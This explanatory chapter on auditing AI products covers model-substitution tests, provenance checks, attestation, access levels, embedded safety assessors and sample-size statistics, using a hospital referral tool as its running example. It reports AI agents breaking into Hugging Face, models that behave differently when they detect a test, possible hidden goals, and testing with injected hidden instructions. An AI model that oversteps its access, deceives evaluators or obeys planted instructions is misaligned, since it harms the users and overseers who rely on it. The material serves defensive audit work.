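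The cheapest of these tests, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses five questions that the model answers by choosing from a short list. Each audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with reported costs. The test reached the right decision more than 99% of the time for each of these four models.

A flagged endpoint needs further checking even when the test works as designed, because these tests usually have a 5% chance of flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model. If one endpoint in 96 serves a substitute, as Parikh confirmed on OpenRouter, an auditor who tests them all should expect about five false alarms alongside the real one.

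### Why an honest endpoint can fail

A language model computes the probability of each next word from all the text before it. If the host adds a line before the auditor's question, the same weights give different probabilities and therefore a different mix of answers. The equality test correctly detects that the answers differ, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the host is running a different model.

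Wang and colleagues showed this with five open-weight models whose weights they left unchanged. Gao and colleagues' test rejected three of the five when the system prompt was a single space. The rank-based test rejected all five when given a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks, without considering the wording of its answers.

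| Test | Substitutions or altered versions caught | Honest trials flagged after a change of prompt or settings | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | 77.4% (median, altered versions) | 10 of 15 in one study, 29 of 30 in another | Under $1 |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Varies; mostly misses 8-bit versions | 8 of 15 | 100 calls, plus running a local copy |
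| AgentProv (Wang and colleagues) | 630 of 630 pairs of models | 1 of 15 | Under $1 |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | 155 of 155 | 0 of 30 | Up to $0.67 |
| Short-list choices (Miao and colleagues) | Over 99% of decisions correct for four models | From none to all, depending on the model and the change | $0.003 to $0.048 |

The figures out of 15 come from Wang and colleagues and those out of 30 from Fang and colleagues. Each group chose the prompts for its comparison and found that its own test performed best, so an auditor should expect somewhat worse results in practice. Miao and colleagues report that their own test rejected an honest GPT-6 Sol endpoint in every audit after larger changes, such as a persona or a long added passage.

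The referral tool's vendor has certainly written instructions for judging letters. If the auditor can't reach the endpoint without them, the trusted copy should receive the same instructions. The number of input tokens on the bill can reveal undisclosed text added to the prompt. Parikh was billed for 1,247 input tokens when asking Grok 4.7 a one-line question, compared with 12 for the same question to GPT-4o. But a normal bill doesn't rule out added text, because several GPT-5 models gave the correct date even though the billed tokens didn't include any text containing it.

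### Whether one model derives from another

When a vendor sells a model under its own brand, the auditor may have no claimed model to compare it with. The auditor can still ask what the vendor built it from. The answer matters because a derived model can inherit its parent's faults, and others may already have tested the parent.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether one model was derived from another by looking for unusual mistakes that the two share. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the suspected parent and keep 40 on which it reliably picks a particular wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. They then ask the model being checked those 40 questions, with the options in several orders, and count how often it picks the same wrong answers. In one comparison, a version of a Qwen model trained to follow instructions matched its parent on 39 of the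 40, while an unrelated model matched on 10. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be flagged, the test found 87.8% of related pairs. The auditor needs the parent's numerical score for each option, so the parent must be open-weight or its developer must help.

A match suggests that one model was built from another but doesn't prove it. The company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 and has not named a base model for it. Parikh found that Palmyra's answers were closest to those of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, and vice versa. Parikh reports that Bruckner found the two models' answers about as similar as two halves of a single model's answers usually are. Writer may have built Palmyra on Qwen3, but similar training data might have the same effect.

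### What a passed test leaves open

Parikh's method always identifies an endpoint as one of the models it has profiles for. If the endpoint runs any other model, the method returns the closest profiled one. Parikh has not tested a way to return "none of these".

A host can also send only some requests to a substitute. On the day of Parikh's audit, ten requests for Maverick went to OpenRouter without specifying a host, and four came back with the token counts of the endpoint that served Gemma. Smaller shares are easy to miss, since a substitute that handles 5% of requests answers only about two of 40 questions. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, the substitute had to handle between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF caught it 95% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that asks for random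 numbers and strings. For pairs of models that it could separate well, IRIS caught a 30% share in 85% of trials. More requests give a better estimate of the share. In simulations by Miao and colleagues in which a substitute handled half the traffic, the typical error fell from 6 percentage points with 250 requests to under 2 with 2,500. The auditor should therefore spread the questions over several days and ask the vendor to fix one host in its settings.

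Close versions of one model are hard to tell apart. When Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character, they distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. A more sensitive test, IRIS, can distinguish hosts even when they serve the same model. It did so for 14 of 15 pairs, because the hosts differed in quantisation and in the software that ran the model.

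A provider that knows how a test works can adapt to it, so a pass is weaker evidence when the provider has a motive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a passed equality test as a guarantee that the provider serves the model it claims to, because the result covers only the samples tested. The result also covers only the day of the test, so the hospital will need to repeat the test after launch.

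### Hashes and hardware attestation

If the hospital holds the weights, the auditor can compare file hashes instead of inferring the model from its answers. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a standard cryptographic function such as SHA-256, so if the hash matches the published one, the hospital's copy is identical to the developer's. The check takes minutes, even for a large model.

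The auditor should get the published hash from the developer, not from whoever supplied the file. The auditor should also hash the files that accompany the weights, including the settings, the prompt template and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour). A mismatch may be innocent, since quantising a model or converting it to another format changes the hash. Even if the hashes match, the auditor has to confirm that the running software loads that file, because the hash only identifies what is on the disk.

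When the model runs on someone else's machine, hardware attestation can provide similar evidence. Bruckner and Parikh both cite earlier work that recommended trusted hardware because checks based on outputs are unreliable. The host runs the model in a protected part of a processor, and the processor holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. The auditor sends a new random number so that the host can't reuse an old report. The processor then signs a report containing that number and a hash of the software it has loaded. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of reviewed software.

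A basic attestation report may cover the code but not the weights. To include the weights, the code must hash them as it loads them and add the hash to the report. The report must also be tied to the encrypted connection that carries the hospital's letters, or one machine could produce the report while another answered. With both, attestation proves that particular code and weights were running on genuine hardware at the other end of the connection. The proof depends on trust in the manufacturer and on the machine's physical security, because researchers with physical access have defeated such protections. The vendor's host also has to support attestation, so the hospital should ask for it before signing the contract.

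Attestation can also work for closed models, because a developer can publish a hash of the weights without releasing them. The hospital can compare that hash with one recorded by an outside evaluator to check whether the evaluator's results apply to the weights now running.

Neither a hash nor an attestation report shows that a model is safe. If someone had trained the referral model to mark every letter from one clinic as routine, its hash would still match and the processor would still sign the report.

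## Choosing the claims to test, the auditor and the access

Once the hospital knows which model its referral tool runs on, it has to decide what to test. Managers usually start by asking "Is it safe?" or something similar, which is too broad to test. The auditor narrows the question by asking who might come to harm and how. With the referral tool, the main danger is that an urgent letter waits in the routine pile. A testable claim about that danger specifies a population of cases, a measure, a threshold, and a consequence if the tool misses the threshold.

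The hospital should write down all four before anyone runs a test. If it first sees the tool flag 92 of every 100 urgent letters, 90 will look like a sensible threshold. The clerks' current performance is a good guide to the threshold, because a tool that misses more urgent letters than they do is hard to justify. The hospital should also agree the consequence early, or a failed test may lead only to an argument about whether the test was fair.

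### Three vague claims, rewritten

The table rewrites three claims of the kind that appear in brochures. The thresholds are invented, and a real hospital would set its own.

| The vendor's claim | Population | Measure | Threshold | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly accurate" | Last year's letters from every clinic, including scanned and handwritten ones | Share of urgent letters flagged, and share of routine letters flagged | At least 95% of urgent letters and at most 20% of routine ones | Staff must read every letter the tool does not flag |
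| "Secure against manipulation" | 200 urgent letters that the tool flags correctly, each with a hidden instruction added by a tester | Number that the tool now treats as routine | None | The vendor fixes the fault and a different tester tries again |
| "A clinician stays in control" | The 32 urgent letters that the tool missed, mixed into the routine pile | Number that staff pull out within two working days | At least 28 | The hospital does not buy the tool |

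The accuracy claim needs two measures because either one alone is easy to satisfy. Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 letters a year and 500 are urgent. A tool that flags nothing is right about 9,500 letters, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A tool that flags everything catches every urgent letter but saves nobody any work. Under the 20% limit on routine letters, consultants would read up to 1,900 of them early each year.

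The result of testing the security claim depends on the tester as well as the tool. An attacker chooses the wording that works, so 200 letters written by someone in an afternoon are weaker evidence than 200 written by a specialist who had two weeks and a copy of the vendor's instructions to the model. The claim should therefore state the tester's time, skill and knowledge.

The oversight claim is partly about the hospital, so the auditor tests whether staff find urgent letters that the tool missed. The auditor uses letters the tool actually missed, because a tired reader may miss them for the same reason. The letters are a year old, so the test delays nobody's care. Staff should not know which week it takes place. In the earlier test, the tool flagged 368 of 400 urgent letters. If staff find 28 of the other 32, the tool and staff together catch 396, or 99%. If they find only eight, the total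 is 376, or 94%, which is below the rate the hospital wanted from the tool alone.

### Claims that resist rewriting

Some claims are vague only because nobody has chosen a measure. The claim "the tool is unbiased" becomes testable once the hospital decides which patients to compare and what difference would matter.

The claim "the model has no hidden goals" is harder to test. Its population is every situation the model might meet, which nobody can sample fairly. Its threshold is zero, and no number of clean tests can establish that. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure a goal separately from the behaviour it might cause, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently during the test.

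An auditor can test narrower claims that are relevant to the same worry. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo split the question into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Internal use, for example, leaves records that an auditor can count and sample. All four claims could still be true of a model that has a hidden goal but has not yet had a reason to pursue it.

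### Where the criteria come from

Laws and standards supply some of the criteria but seldom set numerical thresholds. Some rules apply across sectors. Banks also have their supervisors' guidance on models, and many medical tools need a regulator's review.

The EU's AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on, for example, data, record-keeping and human oversight. Vendors may do this assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including scoring individuals' credit and running safety functions in water or electricity supply. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If the AI is part of a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, the vendor follows the procedure for that product, which often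 involves a notified body. A bank's lending tool could therefore reach the market with only its vendor's own assessment, while the hospital's referral tool would probably need outside review if it counts as a medical device.

These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a buyer who wants the same documents has to ask for them in the contract. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, but the vendor must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the auditor can test that claim.

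The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its 2026 work includes a draft framework for testing and a profile that adapts the risk framework to critical infrastructure. These can help an auditor decide which risks to cover and how to plan tests, but the hospital still has to decide how many missed letters it can accept.

Vendors may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certification auditor examines whether the vendor has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The auditor does not have to test the tool on any referral letters, so a certified vendor can sell a tool that flags only 92 of every 100 urgent letters.

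The certificate supports a different kind of claim, such as "the vendor retests the tool whenever it changes the model". The hospital needs those retests because its own test results lose much of their value when the model changes. It should read the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one of the vendor's offices or products, and then ask the vendor for the records of the last retest.

### What each kind of access can settle

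The auditor should settle the claims before negotiating access, because different claims need different evidence.

| Access | Claims it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How many urgent letters in a sample the tool flags, and whether a particular attack works | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried, and the reasons for any failure |
| Documents and staff | Whether the vendor set rules for releasing an update, and who can change the model's instructions | Whether the documents match the product now running |
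| Training data | Whether the test letters were also in the training data, and whether the developer used patient records | What the model learned from the data |
| Logs | Which model version answered on a given day, and how quickly staff read unflagged letters | Anything that nobody logged, and situations that have not arisen yet |
| Weights | Whether the model is the one the developer published, and whether retraining brings out a suspected ability | Whether a behaviour is absent, and how the rest of the product performs |

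Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has little basis for generalising from them. The auditor also cannot tell whether a safe answer is due to the model or to a filter placed in front of it, and the filter may be easier to defeat. Asking the model to explain its answer does not help much, because the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

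An auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks by calculating, rather than guessing, which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or train the model briefly to see whether it regains an ability it appeared to lack. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code, data and internal test results, so they can aim their tests at likely weaknesses.

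*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, black-box testing works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and yields concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper also says the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the auditor queries the same model and settings that customers get. The two positions are compatible because outputs are enough to test the claim about 95% of urgent letters, whereas a search for hidden behaviour benefits from every kind of access in the table.

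### Secrecy, security and the compromises on offer

Developers object that deeper access could expose their most valuable assets. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two leading developers. Privacy law restricts the sharing of some training data. Developers that share an auditor also worry that their secrets will reach a competitor. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training.

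These risks are real, but a company can also cite them to avoid revealing a weakness. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the sticking point in negotiations is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor might test the weights through a controlled interface that prevents copying, work in a secure room at the company, or sign a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next round. They cite a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used a protected computing environment meant to keep each side's secrets from the other. The trial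 covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Auditors also have to show that they can keep secrets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts the most sensitive to small groups of its staff.

Partial access can come with conditions on publication. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a version with its guardrails removed, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. This was good access, but METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, so readers cannot know what the approval process changed.

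A hospital can use similar compromises with its vendor. A vendor that won't hand over its instructions to the model might let the auditor read them on a screen at its office. Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses any access without a good reason, the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The audit report should then list the affected claim as unsupported.

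### Four levels of assurance

Two audits may reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on trust. The cost estimates for these levels are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
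|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
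| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, and authority to examine any system or decision | The auditor can see all major training runs and found none undisclosed | Tampered monitoring, colluding parties or compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

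In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The levels are also meant to reduce "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a developer's best-known model well controlled, while the referral tool's vendor uses a smaller, cheaper model that nobody examined. An auditor might also test a model with its filters on and miss that another customer receives it with the filters off.

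Few hospitals could pay for even an AAL-1 audit of a developer, and most would have no right to demand one. But they can make a habit of stating what an auditor took on trust. For example, "the tool passed" is a less useful finding than "the tool flagged 384 of 400 urgent letters, and we relied on the vendor's statement that the live version has the same instructions".

### Assessors inside the developers

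Developers have recently begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to CNA, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The arrangement is probably closest to AAL-2, since AAL-3 requires full access to every model.

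Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators may have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

The first large test of these terms came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

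OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining covert behaviour. METR is looking at alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring. Its work focuses on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analysing training runs mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

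The time allowed varies. Apollo has a team of six for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Under Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

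Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

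The company's control over interviews seems the more serious limit. Employees can tell an assessor what the company left out of its documents, but they are less likely to volunteer a problem if they need the company's approval before a substantive conversation.

Time also limits what assessors can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers described these agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

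### What a hospital or bank can take from these reports

A report from inside a developer can give the hospital evidence about things it cannot examine itself, such as whether training rewarded deception or whether the developer's monitoring works. If an assessor finds that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the hospital's auditor has reason to make the test letters look like ordinary work and to rely more on shadow mode.

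The auditor first has to check that the report covers the model in the product. Assessors often study unreleased models or versions from partway through training, while the vendor may use a cheaper model from last year. The auditor then reads the scope, the date and the description of any redactions. The scope of METR's November report, for example, is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so a hospital would learn almost nothing from it about referral letters.

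Even a report on the right model does not cover the rest of the product. The assessors have not seen the vendor's instructions, the software that truncates long letters or the staff who read the letters marked routine. Similarly, a bank cannot use a finding that a model did not try to subvert its developer as evidence about whether the model misreads the income of self-employed applicants.

### What New York's mandatory audits show about independence

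Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, as vendors usually do. New York City's Local Law 144 provides some evidence of how auditing works when a law requires an independent auditor but lets the audited company choose one. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result.

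Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. They could not say how many of the remaining employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under it. Two companies with the same software can reach different answers if one gives its scores more weight. Almost none of the published results were low enough to raise suspicion of discrimination by the usual standard. The researchers' explanation, reported in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, is that employers probably published favourable audits and withheld the others because an audit that showed bias could attract a lawsuit.

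These audits measure the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American employment law, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold and requires no action if the ratio is low. The law therefore supplies only part of a testable claim.

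The population was often unclear too. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 20 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would fall to 40/120 and their ratio to 0.67. If all 20 women advanced instead, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others.

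Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had used data that could not have revealed bias, such as randomly generated scores in place of real applicants' scores. The law also lets an employer rely on pooled data from other companies, so the audit on its website may include few or none of its own applicants. One auditor issued "pass" judgements even where data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Three firms produced more than half of the reports.

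The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

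This evidence shows that banning auditors from having financial stakes is not enough when the company under audit controls the choice of auditor, the data and publication. It does not prove that the auditors biased their results to please clients, because it leaves out unpublished audits and the rules allowed many of the faults.

A hospital can avoid much of this by hiring the auditor itself. The auditor, not the vendor, should draw the test letters from the hospital's records. The auditor should disclose any past work for the vendor, and its fee should not depend on the result. The vendor may correct factual errors in the draft, but the full report should go to the hospital's board even if the hospital decides not to buy the tool.

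## How many test cases a safety claim needs

The hospital's records software includes a model that summarises patients' notes. Suppose clinicians check 1,000 of its summaries against the original notes and find no serious error, such as a missing allergy. The hospital can't conclude that the model never makes serious errors, because a model that makes them rarely will often produce 1,000 summaries without one. But the auditor can use the result to work out how high the error rate could be.

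Call the chance of a serious error p. The chance that one summary has no serious error is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent summaries all have none is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rules out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n cases finds no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 summaries, the bound is 0.3%. For a hospital that produces 200,000 summaries a year, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 600 serious errors a year. The 95% confidence is a property of the method. If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no serious errors.

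| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still possible | Errors in 200,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to public tests of whether models produce harmful answers. Under this bound, a model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, could still have a harmful-answer rate as high as 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass that test 59% of the time. Kaur also looked at nine public disclosures about advanced models and found only one harm rate reported with both the number of failures and the number of cases, which a reader needs to calculate a bound.

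### When a test case fails

If the clinicians find one serious error in the 1,000 summaries, the bound rises to about 0.47%, or 950 errors a year. The vendor may fix the fault and ask the auditor to disregard the error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, so the auditor should refuse and require 1,000 new cases for the fixed version.

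Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A model with an error rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test cases without an error. If the vendor gets five attempts and its fixes don't change the error rate, the chance of at least one error-free run is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The audit report should therefore list every round of testing, including the failed ones.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance that the next case will show a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. They focus on new kinds of failure because a developer can fix or plan for the known ones. They tried the bound on records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show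 that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

### Cases that resemble one another

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 summaries come from the notes of 50 clinicians, 20 each. If one clinician uses unusual abbreviations, the model may misread all 20 of their notes for the same reason, so 20 notes from one clinician provide less information than 20 from different clinicians.

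Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clinician and ρ is the correlation between results from the same clinician. With 20 cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 1,000 summaries are equivalent to about 1,000 / 1.95 = 513 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.58%, or 1,170 errors a year.

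Kaur warns that this effective sample size is an approximation and shouldn't be used in an exact formula. The auditor should report the exact bound for the actual 1,000 cases and a bound from a statistical model that lets the error rate vary between clinicians. When a test does find errors, clustering multiplies the width of the interval around the measured error rate by the square root of the design effect, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which would make the interval 40% wider in this example.

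An auditor can't measure how strongly serious errors cluster from a test that found none, so the correlation has to be estimated from minor errors or earlier tests. The correlation can be much higher than 0.05. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, it was 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers to each prompt, 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which results within a group are perfectly correlated and the group counts as one observation. The hospital would then effectively have 50 cases and a bound of 5.8%.

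The easiest remedy is to draw the same number of summaries from more clinicians. Five summaries from each of 200 clinicians have a design effect of 1.2, so they are equivalent to 833 independent cases. Running the same notes through the model five times is a poor substitute for sampling more widely. Related cases also count for less in red teaming. Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert as a single attempt if each builds on the last.

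### Errors the grader misses

If the person grading the summaries misses a fifth of the serious errors, a test that finds none limits only the rate of errors the grader would have caught. The bound on the true rate is then 0.3% / 0.8 = 0.375%, or 750 errors a year. Including the clustering described above raises the bound to roughly 0.73%, more than twice the original figure.

The auditor can plant errors in some summaries to find out what the grader misses. If the grader catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 67%, and at that rate the simple bound would rise to 0.45%. The planted errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, because a plausible wrong dose is harder to spot than an absurd one.

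Hospitals may want to use a second AI model as the grader because it can read thousands of summaries cheaply. Such graders also raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Written for errors, it is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

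For example, a grader might flag 5% of summaries as containing an error, minor or serious. If it flags 80% of the summaries that contain errors and 3% of those that don't, the corrected error rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 3.8%. Because a small mistake about the grader's accuracy can change the result this much, Lee and colleagues calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled cases used to measure the grader.

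Those measurements may not carry over to another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores graders on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 when judging one model's answers and 0.38 when judging another's. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates could make the better model look worse. If the vendor replaces the model behind the summaries, the auditor has to measure the grader again.

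An AI grader can still save a lot of human work if people check a random sample of its decisions. In the coding experiment, this reduced the human judgements that Li and colleagues needed from 3,045 to 896, but the agents had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

### Why subgroups need their own samples

The referral tool flagged 368 of 400 urgent letters, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool falls short of its 95% criterion. Suppose 50 of those letters were handwritten and the tool flagged 40 of them, or 80%. With only 50 letters, the interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%, so the tool could be missing anywhere from a ninth to a third of urgent handwritten letters.

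Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points either side would take around 250 urgent handwritten letters. Routine letters don't help, because they can't show whether the tool detects urgency.

A clean overall result can also miss a high error rate in a small group. If 3% of the hospital's patients are children, a random sample of 1,000 summaries includes about 30 of theirs. If all 30 are clean, the error rate for children could still be as high as 9.5%, even though the bound for all patients is 0.3%. The auditor can test more children's summaries, say 300 of the 1,000, but must then correct the overall error rate by weighting the results. Each child's summary counts as 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.1 of a summary, and each adult's as 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Li and colleagues' method uses this kind of weighting. Weighting works only when the auditor knows how the test differs from real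 use, and it can't correct for a group that the test left out.

The hospital should choose the subgroups before the test. An auditor who examines 20 subgroups after seeing the results, at 95% confidence, can expect about one to look unusual by chance.

### Test cases unlike the hospital's own

These calculations apply only to cases like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that operating systems, for example, fail far more often at some sites than at others. A vendor's clean result from a hospital with typed notes is weak evidence that the system will work at one where half the notes are scanned. A sample of ordinary cases also won't cover a trigger that someone chose to escape testing.

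Published benchmarks resemble local use even less. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked. One model may clearly beat another on the benchmark even when there isn't enough evidence that it is better on similar questions in general. Neither figure measures accuracy on referral letters unless the benchmark includes some.

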